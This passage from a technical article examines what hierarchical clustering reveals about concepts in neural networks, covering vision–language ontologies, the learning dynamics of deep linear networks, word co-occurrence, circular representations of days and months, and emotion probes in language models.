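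The upper branches of two models' trees may agree with human categories equally well while the lower branches have little in common. The same study tried to match the objects in each model to those in human data using only the distances between objects, without their names. This method paired 26 per cent of the 1,854 objects correctly for the best CLIP model, but no more than 1.5 per cent for any model trained without labels or captions, even when the researchers selected that model's most favorable solution.

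### Putting names on the branches

CLIP, ALIGN, FLAVA and SigLIP are *vision–language models*. They have one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings the vector of a photograph close to the vector of its caption. An analyst can therefore name a branch automatically by averaging the vectors below it and finding a word whose text vector is close to that average.

In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) clustered CLIP's text vectors for the names of ten classes of photographs, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks. An *ontology* here is a formal scheme of categories and their relations. The researchers tested three distances with four linkages, including complete linkage. To name the branches, they drew candidates from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, through relations such as "is a", "part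 of" and "has property". They gave each branch the candidate name closest to the average of its vectors.

Keser and colleagues present two trees as evidence that better models have more plausible hierarchies. Following the branches of a large CLIP model's tree classified 92 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 46 per cent for a smaller model's tree. However, the large model also had better-worded text, such as "a photo of a cat" instead of "cat", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. They also chose the distance settings that worked best for each tree as measured against human labels, which favors trees that resemble human categories.

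Schwalbe and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with 13 models and collections of 10 to 1,000 classes, including one of 200 bird species. The leaves were class centroids computed from images, from text or from both, joined by cosine distance and average linkage. Their naming procedure has three steps:

1. Give each inner node the average of its two children's vectors, scaled to length 1.
2. Turn the nouns and adjectives in WordNet into text vectors, using their synonyms and definitions.
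3. Assign a different word to every node so that the total cosine distance between nodes and words is as small as possible.

The procedure names every node, even if the fit is poor, and a node may miss its closest word because another node has taken it. In a tree built only from images, the procedure labeled the branch with bird and deer "avifaunal". The branch's vector lies between those of the two classes, and the procedure had to give it some name, so the label is no evidence that SigLIP treats deer as birdlike.

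### Do better models have more human trees?

Schwalbe and colleagues compared their trees with three large ontologies: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. They place each node at the lowest category in the ontology that covers all of its leaves. If the ontology has a downward path of δ steps from a parent's category to its child's, the link between them scores

*s* = min(1, 2/δ)

and it scores 0 if there is no such path. One or two steps earn full marks and four steps earn 0.5. The tree's *hierarchical consistency* is the average over all its links.

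This score penalizes strange merges less than it seems to. In an ontology that is a tree, the path always exists, because the lowest category that covers a group of leaves can't be below the one that covers only part of the group. A strange merge therefore lowers the score only if it makes the paths long. Bird and deer might merge at "vertebrate", for example, which would lower the score very little if that category is only a few steps above each. The averages for the 13 models were correspondingly close together, at 0.77 to 0.79 for Yago and 0.86 to 0.89 for both SUMO and OpenCyc.

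Schwalbe and colleagues report a trade-off between how accurately a model classifies and how human-like its tree is. Across 156 experiments, accuracy had a correlation of −0.46 with consistency under SUMO, −0.30 under Yago and −0.22 under OpenCyc. But these experiments combine collections that differ in both accuracy and consistency. Average accuracy was 49 per cent on the bird species and 87 per cent on the ten-class collection, while SUMO consistency was about 0.98 on the birds and 0.81 on the ten classes. Such differences can produce a negative correlation even if better models don't have worse trees. The most accurate of the 13 models, a version of SigLIP, had the highest average consistency under both Yago and SUMO. Neither the 2024 claim nor the 2026 one seems well supported.

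The choice between images and text has a much larger effect on the tree. To compare the image tree and the text tree of the same model, Schwalbe and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one into the other. They scaled the count so that deleting one tree entirely and building the other from scratch would score 1. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 leaves differ by about 0.54. This measure is sensitive to the exact arrangement of every branch, so the two trees may still share their broad divisions, but their details depend on which encoder supplied the vectors. Text trees were slightly more consistent with the ontologies, by 0.015 on average, although image trees were marginally more consistent with SUMO on the ten-class collection.

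Large trees were also poor summaries of the vectors. Schwalbe and colleagues classified images by starting at the root and repeatedly moving to the child with the closest vector. With ten classes, this method was 94 per cent as accurate as comparing the image with every class directly. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it was only 26 per cent as accurate. The ImageNet trees were 51 levels deep on average, although a balanced tree would need only ten, so there were many chances to choose the wrong child.

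An analyst can also change the tree after training. For four of the models, Schwalbe and colleagues trained a small additional network to move the embeddings so that two of the ten classes swapped places in the tree. Accuracy, measured with text vectors, fell by 17 to 21 percentage points. Part of this loss may come from the added network's errors, but the experiment suggests that imposing a preferred hierarchy on finished embeddings reduces accuracy.

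### Which divisions recur?

The studies differ in nearly every choice that affects a tree:

| Items | Models | Vectors | Distance and linkage | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken to a child | Six small language models | Word embeddings | Cosine; linkage not stated | Eight early-vocabulary categories |
| News tokens | BERT and six other transformers | Hidden states | Squared Euclidean; Ward | Parts of speech, WordNet and others |
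| Tokens from classification tasks | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 | Last hidden states | Squared Euclidean; Ward | Effect on the model's output |
| ImageNet photographs | InceptionV3 | Last hidden states | Not stated | Human similarity ratings |
| THINGS objects | 24 image models | Final embeddings | Euclidean; Ward | 20 human categories |
| Ten photograph classes | CLIP | Text embeddings | Three distances; four linkages | ConceptNet |
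| 10 to 1,000 photograph classes | 13 vision–language models | Class centroids | Cosine; average | SUMO, OpenCyc, Yago |

In language models, the noun–verb division has the broadest support. It appears in Elman's network, in every network trained on speech to a single child, and in the upper layers of BERT and most of its relatives. Because it appears across such different architectures and methods, it is unlikely to be a product of one linkage rule. However, all of these networks learned from text, where nouns and verbs already occur in different contexts.

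The division between living and nonliving things is nearly as common. Elman's nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the broad-label image classifier separated natural from artificial things. In one of the SigLIP trees, vehicles form their own branch, which divides into motor vehicles and boats. The evidence is less uniform than for nouns and verbs, because several studies report how well the clusters match a whole set of categories but not which split comes first.

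Finer categories depend much more on the model and the layer. Spelling is prominent in multilingual models and in lower layers, and sentiment becomes prominent after training for sentiment. The largest language model in these studies is the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the fine categories in today's strongest models.

Where the trees depart from human taxonomies, they often seem to group things that appear in similar contexts. Mothers and maids appear in similar sentences, and birds and deer in similar scenery. BERT's groups of land, sea and flying animals follow habitat more than ancestry, whereas WordNet arranges animals largely by biological kinship. The separate branch for dogs in the broad-label image classifier's tree probably has a simpler cause. Dogs appear in more than ten per cent of ImageNet's photographs, and Peterson and colleagues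 say this is why they are separated from all other natural things.

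## Why do the trees resemble human taxonomies, and how much was already in the data?

Elman's network grouped words by class without being given a list of classes, and Peterson and colleagues' image classifier separated natural things from artificial ones without labels for that distinction. The usual explanation is that these divisions are already in the training data. A canary shares more properties with a salmon than with an oak, and people tend to mention related things together when they write. Networks learn these regularities during training, usually the broadest ones first.

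### Four living things

The clearest version of this explanation is in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli. They study a *deep linear network*, which has a hidden layer but only ever multiplies its input by weights. The network receives an item and has to output the item's properties. Their small example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, here with seven properties:

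| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) rewrites such a table *Y* as a sum of simple patterns, called modes:

*Y* = Σ *s* · *u* *v*ᵀ

Each mode has a list *v* of weights for the items, a list *u* of weights for the properties, and a singular value *s*, which measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. Four modes reproduce this table exactly:

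| Mode | canary | salmon | oak | rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The broad distinction has a larger singular value than the fine ones because of how the items share properties. Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each of the remaining two items. The square of the animal–plant singular value is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the square of the canary–salmon value is 3 − 2 = 1. The more properties the two animals share, the stronger the animal–plant mode and the weaker the canary–salmon mode.

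### Why the broad distinctions come first

If training starts from small random weights, each mode grows from a tiny initial strength ε to its full strength *s*. The time this takes is approximately

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.001, the network has learned what all four items share by 3.0τ, the animal–plant distinction by 4.3τ and the two fine distinctions by 6.9τ.

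The order depends on the hidden layer. The correction to each layer's weights passes through the other layer, so a mode grows in proportion to its current strength, and a large singular value makes it grow faster. Without a hidden layer, the corresponding times are 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so the network learns everything at about the same time.

The same equations give the hidden states, and therefore the tree. At 2.5τ, the two animals merge at a height of 0.51, as do the two plants, and the two pairs merge at 1.21. By the end of training, these heights are 1.41 and 1.65. Partway through, the network barely distinguishes a canary from a salmon, and its output for whether the salmon can fly is 0.38 when it should be 0. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

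If we cluster the columns of the property table directly, without the network, the tree has the same branches, with merges at 1.41 and 2. The whole taxonomy that the network learned was therefore already in the data. The animal–plant split is taller in the data than in the trained network. In general, for this kind of network trained from small weights, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the similarity matrix of the hidden states, so strong distinctions stand out less in the hidden layer.

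Saxe and colleagues extend the result to larger trees by imitating evolution. Each property starts at the root of a family tree and passes down the branches, with a small chance of changing on each branch. The modes of the resulting data follow the branches, and broader branches usually have larger singular values. But if the members of a category tend to have opposite properties, a finer distinction can have the larger singular value, and the network then learns it first.

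The theory also assumes slow training, small starting weights, and inputs that are roughly unrelated to one another. Photographs badly violate the last assumption. With large starting weights, the trees of two networks need not match the data or each other.

### From properties to words

Language models are trained on text rather than a table of properties, but the text implies a similar table. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average and show that, for an idealized and very flexible network, the embeddings reflect the SVD of the resulting table. When the training objective is squared error, Saxe's result carries over, and the network learns modes with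 larger singular values faster.

The toy dataset consists of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", followed by the name of an organism. The strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. No mode represents what all the organisms share, because subtracting the averages removed it.

This explains how a hierarchy gets from the text into the embeddings. It leaves open why ordinary text would contain anything like a biologist's or a lexicographer's hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from an observation about this. Words that are close together in WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English words by "is-a" relations, also tend to appear near each other in text. They measure co-occurrence by

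*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. *M* is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and it can't go above 2 or below −2. In English Wikipedia, with a window of 16 words, its average falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet.

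The theory turns this into two assumptions:

- *M* depends only on the number of WordNet steps between two words. Real pairs scatter around the average, and the theory ignores the scatter.
- *M* is always positive and gets smaller with every step.

It applies to word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the idealized case, the dot products between word2vec vectors equal the entries of *M*, so *M* is also the similarity matrix of the embeddings. The eigenvectors of *M* are patterns of weights over the words, much like the modes above, and each eigenvalue measures the strength of its pattern.

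Nava and Wyart prove two theorems for a regular tree in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. According to the first, the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each one either gives the same weight to all words at the same depth or has opposite weights on the two sides of a single fork and zeros everywhere else.

The second theorem orders the patterns by strength. The strongest pattern has only positive weights, which vary only with depth, so it doesn't separate any branches. The leading pattern of a higher fork is at least as strong as that of a lower one. Broad divisions therefore come before fine ones, as in Saxe's theory, though here they are ordered by strength rather than time.

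Their example tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The curve they fit to Wikipedia is *M* = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 *d*), where *d* is the number of steps between two words in the tree. For these seven words, the curve gives a depth pattern with an eigenvalue of 3.47, followed by a pattern that separates plant from animal, with an eigenvalue of 2.71. The next two patterns separate flower from tree and bird from fish, and both have an eigenvalue of 1.80.

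A dendrogram shows the same hierarchy much less clearly. According to the same curve, "bird" and "fish" are 1.90 apart in Euclidean distance, while "bird" and "flower" are 1.98 apart. Clustering the four bottom words would give the right tree, but the top merge would be only 4 per cent higher than the merges below it, so a little scatter in the distances could easily group "bird" with "flower". The eigenvectors are more robust because each one combines evidence from many pairs of words.

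### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested many more words than the seven in the example. They kept 11,735 WordNet nouns, sampled regular trees of 15 words from these (up to 5,000 trees for each top word), and compared the strongest patterns in the embeddings with the predicted ones. As a baseline, they shuffled the vectors among the words.

The word2vec vectors matched the predictions substantially better than the shuffled ones, for words about organisms, words about cognition and many other groups. Nava and Wyart didn't train a network to get these vectors. They built them from the 2,048 strongest patterns in the co-occurrence matrix, which approximates what word2vec would learn. The hierarchy in the vectors can therefore only come from the text.

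They then repeated the test on the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small open language model that Google released in 2024. These vectors also matched far better than the shuffled ones, with or without whitening. This result is more surprising because Gemma learned by predicting the next word from long contexts, not by counting neighbors.

The theory's exact theorems don't cover real branches of WordNet, which are irregular. Nava and Wyart also removed words with several competing senses, kept only words that are single entries in Gemma's vocabulary, and gave each word one parent where WordNet allows several. Much of everyday vocabulary has several senses, as "bank" does, and would be hard for the theory to handle. They have no theory yet of how a transformer's training leads to the same patterns.

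### Does each sub-category add its own direction?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) consider how a model might use the hierarchy. Suppose adding a vector for "animal" to the final hidden state makes an animal word more likely to come next. If the vector represents only "animal", adding it shouldn't change how likely mammal words are relative to bird words. All animal words must then have the same dot product with the vector, because otherwise adding it would favor some animals over others.

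From this requirement, Park and colleagues prove that the vector for "bird" equals the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at a right angle to it. The vector for "mammal" is the same "animal" vector plus a different second vector. The proof uses whitened output vectors, so the angle is measured after whitening.

Suppose that in this geometry every parent vector has length *p*, every addition has length *c*, and all of these vectors are at right angles to one another. Two sub-categories of the same parent are then √(2*c*²) apart, while two sub-categories of different parents are √(2*c*² + 2*p*²) apart. The second distance is always larger, so a dendrogram built with any of the usual linkages would recover the taxonomy.

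To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

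They also added the difference between two category vectors to the final hidden state and measured the change in the log odds between pairs of words:

| Vector added | Change for that distinction | Change for a finer distinction |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 | −0.06 (mammal or reptile) |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | 0.38 (crystal or food) |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | −0.15 (athlete or player) |

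The averages fit the theory well, but individual pairs fit it less closely. The standard deviation for mammals and reptiles is 1.22, so adding "animal" noticeably favors some mammals over some reptiles and some reptiles over some mammals, though these shifts cancel out on average. The change doesn't depend on the text the model is reading, because it is a dot product with the difference between two output vectors. The experiment therefore tests the last step of the computation and provides little evidence about how earlier layers arrive at "animal".

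*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from those layers. The study fitted linear maps from an item's hidden state to its parent category, including for names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". In Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the right parent for branches left out of its training in 52 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the subject area. The study tested only relations that the model could already answer questions about.

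### Right angles in random data

Random vectors in a space with 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this and the whitening explain Park's results. They found similar pictures for nonsense categories filled with random objects, and for animal categories in an untrained model with random output vectors. Words for joy and sadness also came out at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

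A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose that whitening has made the vectors of six tokens, *a* to *f*, exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Golechha and colleagues invent a category "blegg" that contains *a*, *b* and *c*, with a sub-category "lant" that contains only *a*. If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The categories "blegg" and "lant" mean nothing, but the sub-category "lant" still adds a perpendicular direction, as Park's theorem requires, because "lant" is a subset of "blegg".

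Park and colleagues controlled for this by estimating each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so the words used for "bird" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". The cosine between the parent vector and what the child adds to it then moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, but stayed near 0 with the real ones. This is because an animal word left out of the "animal" sample still has something in common with the words in it, whereas a random vector does not. Right angles alone are not enough to infer a hierarchy, but this control is good evidence that the output vectors reflect one.

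Even so, the hierarchy could arise for reasons other than giving clean control over the output. Nava and Wyart ran the same test on artificial embeddings built from their fitted co-occurrence curve. The children's additions were again almost perpendicular to their parents, while randomly chosen parents gave clearly different angles. They conclude that such organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

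The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The artificial embeddings show that co-occurrence is enough to produce nearly right angles if it falls with WordNet distance, as the theory assumes. Showing that it is the cause in Gemma would require changing the co-occurrences in the training text and retraining the model. Park and colleagues say they describe what linear representations must look like if such representations exist, and do not try to explain why they exist. The two accounts are mostly compatible, but the co-occurrence account matters more for reading a dendrogram because it means that a tree of word statistics could look much the same as a tree of the model's vectors.

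### Clustering the statistics directly

Two researchers in Edinburgh had already made that comparison for Elman's network. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained the same kind of network on sentences from Elman's grammar. It predicted less accurately than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against his 0.05. They then averaged the hidden states in three ways and clustered each set of averages:

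| Hidden states averaged by | Resulting tree |
|---|---|
| current word, as Elman did | nouns and verbs poorly separated |
| the word that comes next | nouns and verbs separate, kinds of noun very clear, kinds of verb less so |
| the change that the current word causes | about as good as averaging by the next word |

One network thus gave a poor tree or a good one depending on how the analysts averaged its hidden states. Averaging by the next word gives the average hidden state just before each word, and Plate objected that these averages can sort words into classes without any learning. The tree with the clearest word classes may therefore be the one that depends least on training.

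Chater and Conkey then repeated the clustering without the network. For each word, they computed the probabilities of the words that follow it in the text and clustered the words by those probabilities. The tree was very similar to the one from averaging by current word, including its weaknesses. They report that the other two trees also have counterparts in the text statistics. In their view, the structure of the data limits how good the clusters can be, and a better training method would give much the same tree.

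The comparison was made by eye and the grammar was tiny, so we can't conclude much from it about larger models. It does clarify what "already in the data" means. The network started with random weights and learned the probabilities from examples, so training put some of the structure into its hidden states, but an hour of counting would have produced the same tree without a network.

### Ten classes from five labels

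With images, researchers can change the labels without changing the pictures, which makes it easier to see where a grouping comes from. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five largely unrelated pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They then trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the five merged labels.

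Classifiers trained for a long time tend to show *neural collapse*, in which the last hidden states of all training pictures with the same label shrink toward a single point. Here too, the hidden states formed five tight clusters, but the two original classes within each cluster were still separate. Yang and colleagues reduced the hidden states to two dimensions, split each cluster in two with *k*-means, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting ten groups. It sorted more than 93 per cent of test pictures correctly into the original ten classes, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

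Airplanes and dogs shared one of the five labels, so the difference between their embeddings must come from the pictures and the way this architecture processes them. In a tree of the ten class centroids, the upper splits would follow the labels, with airplanes and dogs on one branch, and the lowest splits would follow the pictures.

The images also affected the hidden states earlier than the labels did. Partway through training, the hidden states formed ten groups, and the five-group structure became dominant later. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect when they instead split each class at random into two, giving 20 labels. The hidden states first moved toward ten clusters, and the ten classes were still visible at the end.

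Their last comparison used CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes in 20 official groups. When trained only on the group labels, the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the researchers merged the same 100 classes at random, the network separated the classes within a group much better. So a network may lose a distinction between similar things if the labels don't require it, while large differences survive.

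These results are about image classifiers from before 2025, and they depend on the architecture. The hidden sub-classes appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design.

### Three baselines

Three comparisons can help show where a tree's branches come from. Each should use the same items, averaging, distance and linkage as the original tree.

| Baseline | If it gives the same branches | Where it fails |
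|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The inputs and the architecture are enough | An untrained embedding table is just random numbers, so its branches are arbitrary and tell us nothing about where the trained ones came from |
| The raw inputs | The network may only be passing the branches on | Inputs with a separate position for each word are all equally far apart |
| Simple statistics of the training data | Learning those statistics is enough | The result depends on which statistics the analyst thinks of |

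The untrained network is the most common of the three baselines and the easiest to overrate. It is essential for recurrent hidden states, because Kolen's random network produced sensible clusters. It is nearly useless for embedding tables, because even the word2vec vectors of Nava and Wyart would pass it, although they contain only co-occurrence counts. Several random starts are better than one, since a single untrained network can split the items well or badly by chance.

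Clustering the inputs means clustering pixels for an image model, sound spectra for a speech model and windows of letters for NETtalk. This takes minutes and needs no network. For the speaker network, it would show whether the split between men and women is already in the sound.

The analyst can build a baseline tree from statistics such as next-word probabilities, co-occurrence counts, lists of properties or the similarity of the output labels. Rosenberg's table of vowel spellings is an early example of such statistics. The analyst can then correlate the cophenetic distances of the network's tree with those of the baseline tree and examine the pairs of items on which the two disagree most, because any structure that came from the network itself has to be among those pairs.

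A split that is missing from all three baselines but recurs in networks trained from different random weights is a reasonable candidate for something the network added. A deep linear network like Saxe's can't produce such a split, because its hidden states only rescale patterns already in the table of items and properties. Nonlinear networks can combine their inputs in ways that simple counts miss.

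Another task from Chater and Conkey's paper shows what such an addition could look like. In a stream of zeros and ones, every third digit is 1 if the two before it differ and 0 if they are the same. As raw input, the pairs 00 and 11 are as far apart as possible. Counting what follows each single digit doesn't reveal any similarity between them either, since neither digit predicts the third by itself. A network that solves the task would plausibly give 00 and 11 similar hidden states, because both lead to 0. A tree with those two on one branch would then show a grouping that neither the raw pairs nor the single-digit counts could produce.

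It would fail against a slightly richer statistic, the probability of the next digit after each *pair*, which groups 00 with 11. A richer statistic may also produce any category in a language model that seems to go beyond word counts. Anyone who claims that the network added a category should therefore list the statistics that failed to produce it.

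## What does a dendrogram hide when the structure is not a tree?

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree for any table of distances, even if the vectors lie around a circle or in a grid. Comparing a network's tree with a baseline tree can show where a branch came from, but both diagrams would be trees however the vectors were arranged. False branches can look sensible because they still group some items that are close together.

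### Eight points on a circle

Eight points are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and numbered in order. Neighbors are 0.77 apart, and the distances for two, three and four steps are 1.41, 1.85 and 2. Complete linkage can begin by merging 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8, all at 0.77. It then merges the first two pairs at 1.85 and the last two pairs at the same height. The two groups of four join at the root, at height 2.

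The root separates points 4 and 5, which are neighbors on the circle, so the tree places them as far apart as points 1 and 5, which lie on opposite sides.

All eight pairs of neighbors are tied at 0.77, so the boundary could fall elsewhere. Four different trees start by merging neighbors into four pairs, and the root separates each pair of neighbors in exactly one of these trees. Small irregularities in real vectors would break the ties, so a slightly different sample might give a different tree.

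Single linkage avoids the false boundary by merging all the points at 0.77, but it loses their order. The complete-linkage tree has a cophenetic correlation of 0.61, so it would just pass the threshold of 0.6 used in the study of antibody loops.

### Days and months

Language models contain circles like this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched for them by grouping similar features from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. A tree of the twelve months could therefore put December and January on opposite sides of its root, and an analyst might then invent a reason for the split.

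Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles with the same co-occurrence measure *M* that Nava and Wyart used for WordNet nouns. For months, *M* depends mainly on the interval between them, so January is to February roughly as June is to July. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one month, and the eigenvectors of any such table are waves. The strongest waves that vary over the year give month *x* the coordinates

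(*a* cos(2π*x*/12), *a* sin(2π*x*/12))

which trace a circle in calendar order. Weaker waves complete two or more cycles a year and add ripples. The circle survived in embeddings of moderate size even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, because many other words also follow the time of year.

So word statistics can produce a hierarchy for one set of words and a circle for another. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It derives music theory's circle of fifths for major and minor chords.

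A circle of weekdays in a network's hidden states might be a continuous ring, with Monday evening partway to Tuesday, or seven separate points. Engels and colleagues found some support for a ring, since "very early on Monday" shifted the hidden state toward Sunday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested for a ring in Llama 3.1 8B by moving a hidden state around the circle in equal steps and measuring how much each step affected later layers. The effect was small near each weekday and large in between. Hidden states for weekdays in ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters, with little between them. A dendrogram of these hidden states would probably be correct in giving each weekday its own tight branch, but would join those branches arbitrarily.

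The circle affects the models' answers. Engels and colleagues changed only a day's position on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers to prompts like "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months using ordinary addition, not by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The circle seems to represent which month the question names.

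### Categories that cut across each other

Animals have a species and a habitat, so a whale could reasonably merge with a cow or with a shark. A tree has to put one property first. Suppose that four items have a first coordinate for kind and a second for size: mouse (0, 0), elephant (0, 2), scooter (3, 0) and truck (3, 2). Doubling the size coordinate changes the tree:

| | Same kind | Same size | Neither | First merges |
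|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | mouse with elephant, scooter with truck |
| Size doubled | 4 | 3 | 5 | mouse with scooter, elephant with truck |

The top split is animals against vehicles in the original tree and small against large in the second. Both sets of vectors contain both properties, and every linkage method gives the same two trees. Whitening wouldn't determine which split belongs at the top, because the two would tie.

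The property that doesn't determine the top split also becomes hard to recognize. In the original tree, size appears twice, separating the mouse from the elephant and the scooter from the truck, but the diagram doesn't show that these are the same distinction. Something similar may have happened in the tree of speakers, where the top split separated women from men. Below that split, no branch could contain all the Indian speakers or all the American ones, however well the network represented nationality.

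Gupta and colleagues recorded a language model's hidden state at the weekday in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", for 22 clock times and seven days. They then computed the *principal components* of these vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. The first component followed clock time, with 99 per cent of its variance between hours. The weekdays formed a circle in the second and third components, with 96 per cent of the variance there between days.

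Weekday and time of day were almost independent. Clock time moved a weekday around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, which weakens the earlier evidence for a continuous ring. Moving a hidden state along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it in the separate late–early direction changed it by one to two hours.

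A tree of these 154 hidden states might split first by time of day and then repeat the weekdays on each branch, or do the reverse. Neither tree would show that any time of day can be combined with any weekday.

### Distinctions that clustering misses

A network can also represent a distinction without forming clusters. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) looked for 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral") in seven open models with one to nine billion parameters. They gave the models 36,308 Reddit comments, each with one label from human annotators, and a prompt asking for the emotion. They then used *k*-means to cluster the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

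With 28 clusters, the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the human labels was only 0.17 to 0.21 at each model's best layer. In every model, two clusters gave the best silhouette score, which compares an item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. These two clusters roughly matched positive and negative emotion, and 78 to 84 per cent of positive and negative comments fell in the matching cluster, with both kinds weighted equally.

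Iyer and colleagues then trained linear probes on the same hidden states. They scored the probes by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed examples and false alarms, and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones:

| Labels | Macro F1 of the probes |
|---|---|
| 28 labels | 0.36–0.40 |
| 7 families, such as joy and fear | 0.51–0.56 |
| 4 sentiment classes | 0.62–0.65 |

Always answering "neutral", the most common of the 28 labels, would score about 0.02. The hidden states therefore contain a good deal of information about specific emotions, even though the clusters mostly reflect broader ones. The probes beat the models' own answers, which scored at most 0.29 with the 28 labels in the prompt. But the probes were trained on about 25,000 labeled comments, so part of their advantage may come from learning how the annotators used the labels.

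A simple calculation shows how clusters can miss a distinction that a probe finds easily. Suppose that comments expressing fear and sadness differ by 6 on average along one direction, where comments with the same label have a standard deviation of 1. In ten other directions, unrelated to the emotion, all comments vary with a standard deviation of 10. The typical distance is then

- √(2 × 1 + 10 × 2 × 100) ≈ 44.7 between two comments with the same label
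- √(6² + 2 × 1 + 10 × 2 × 100) ≈ 45.1 between two comments with different labels

Individual distances vary by about 10 in either direction, so a difference of 0.4 has almost no effect on which comments merge. A probe can ignore the ten irrelevant directions and, if the values are normally distributed, would mislabel only about one comment in 740.

Averaging comments into centroids also helps. With 100 comments per centroid, two centroids for the same emotion would typically be 4.5 apart, and centroids for fear and sadness would be 7.5 apart. This may partly explain why Iyer and colleagues found that, in all seven models, the centroids of emotions from the same family were more alike than those from different families. A tree of labeled centroids can show a distinction that a tree of single comments doesn't show, but only if the analyst already has the labels.

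Iyer and colleagues call their result "overcompression" relative to the 28 labels, which implies that the models lose something people keep. The study doesn't establish this, and they note that hierarchical clustering of the human judgments behind this dataset also recovered broad sentiment groups. In nested data, the silhouette score tends to be highest at the broadest split, where the gap is widest, so it can peak at two clusters even when there are finer levels below.

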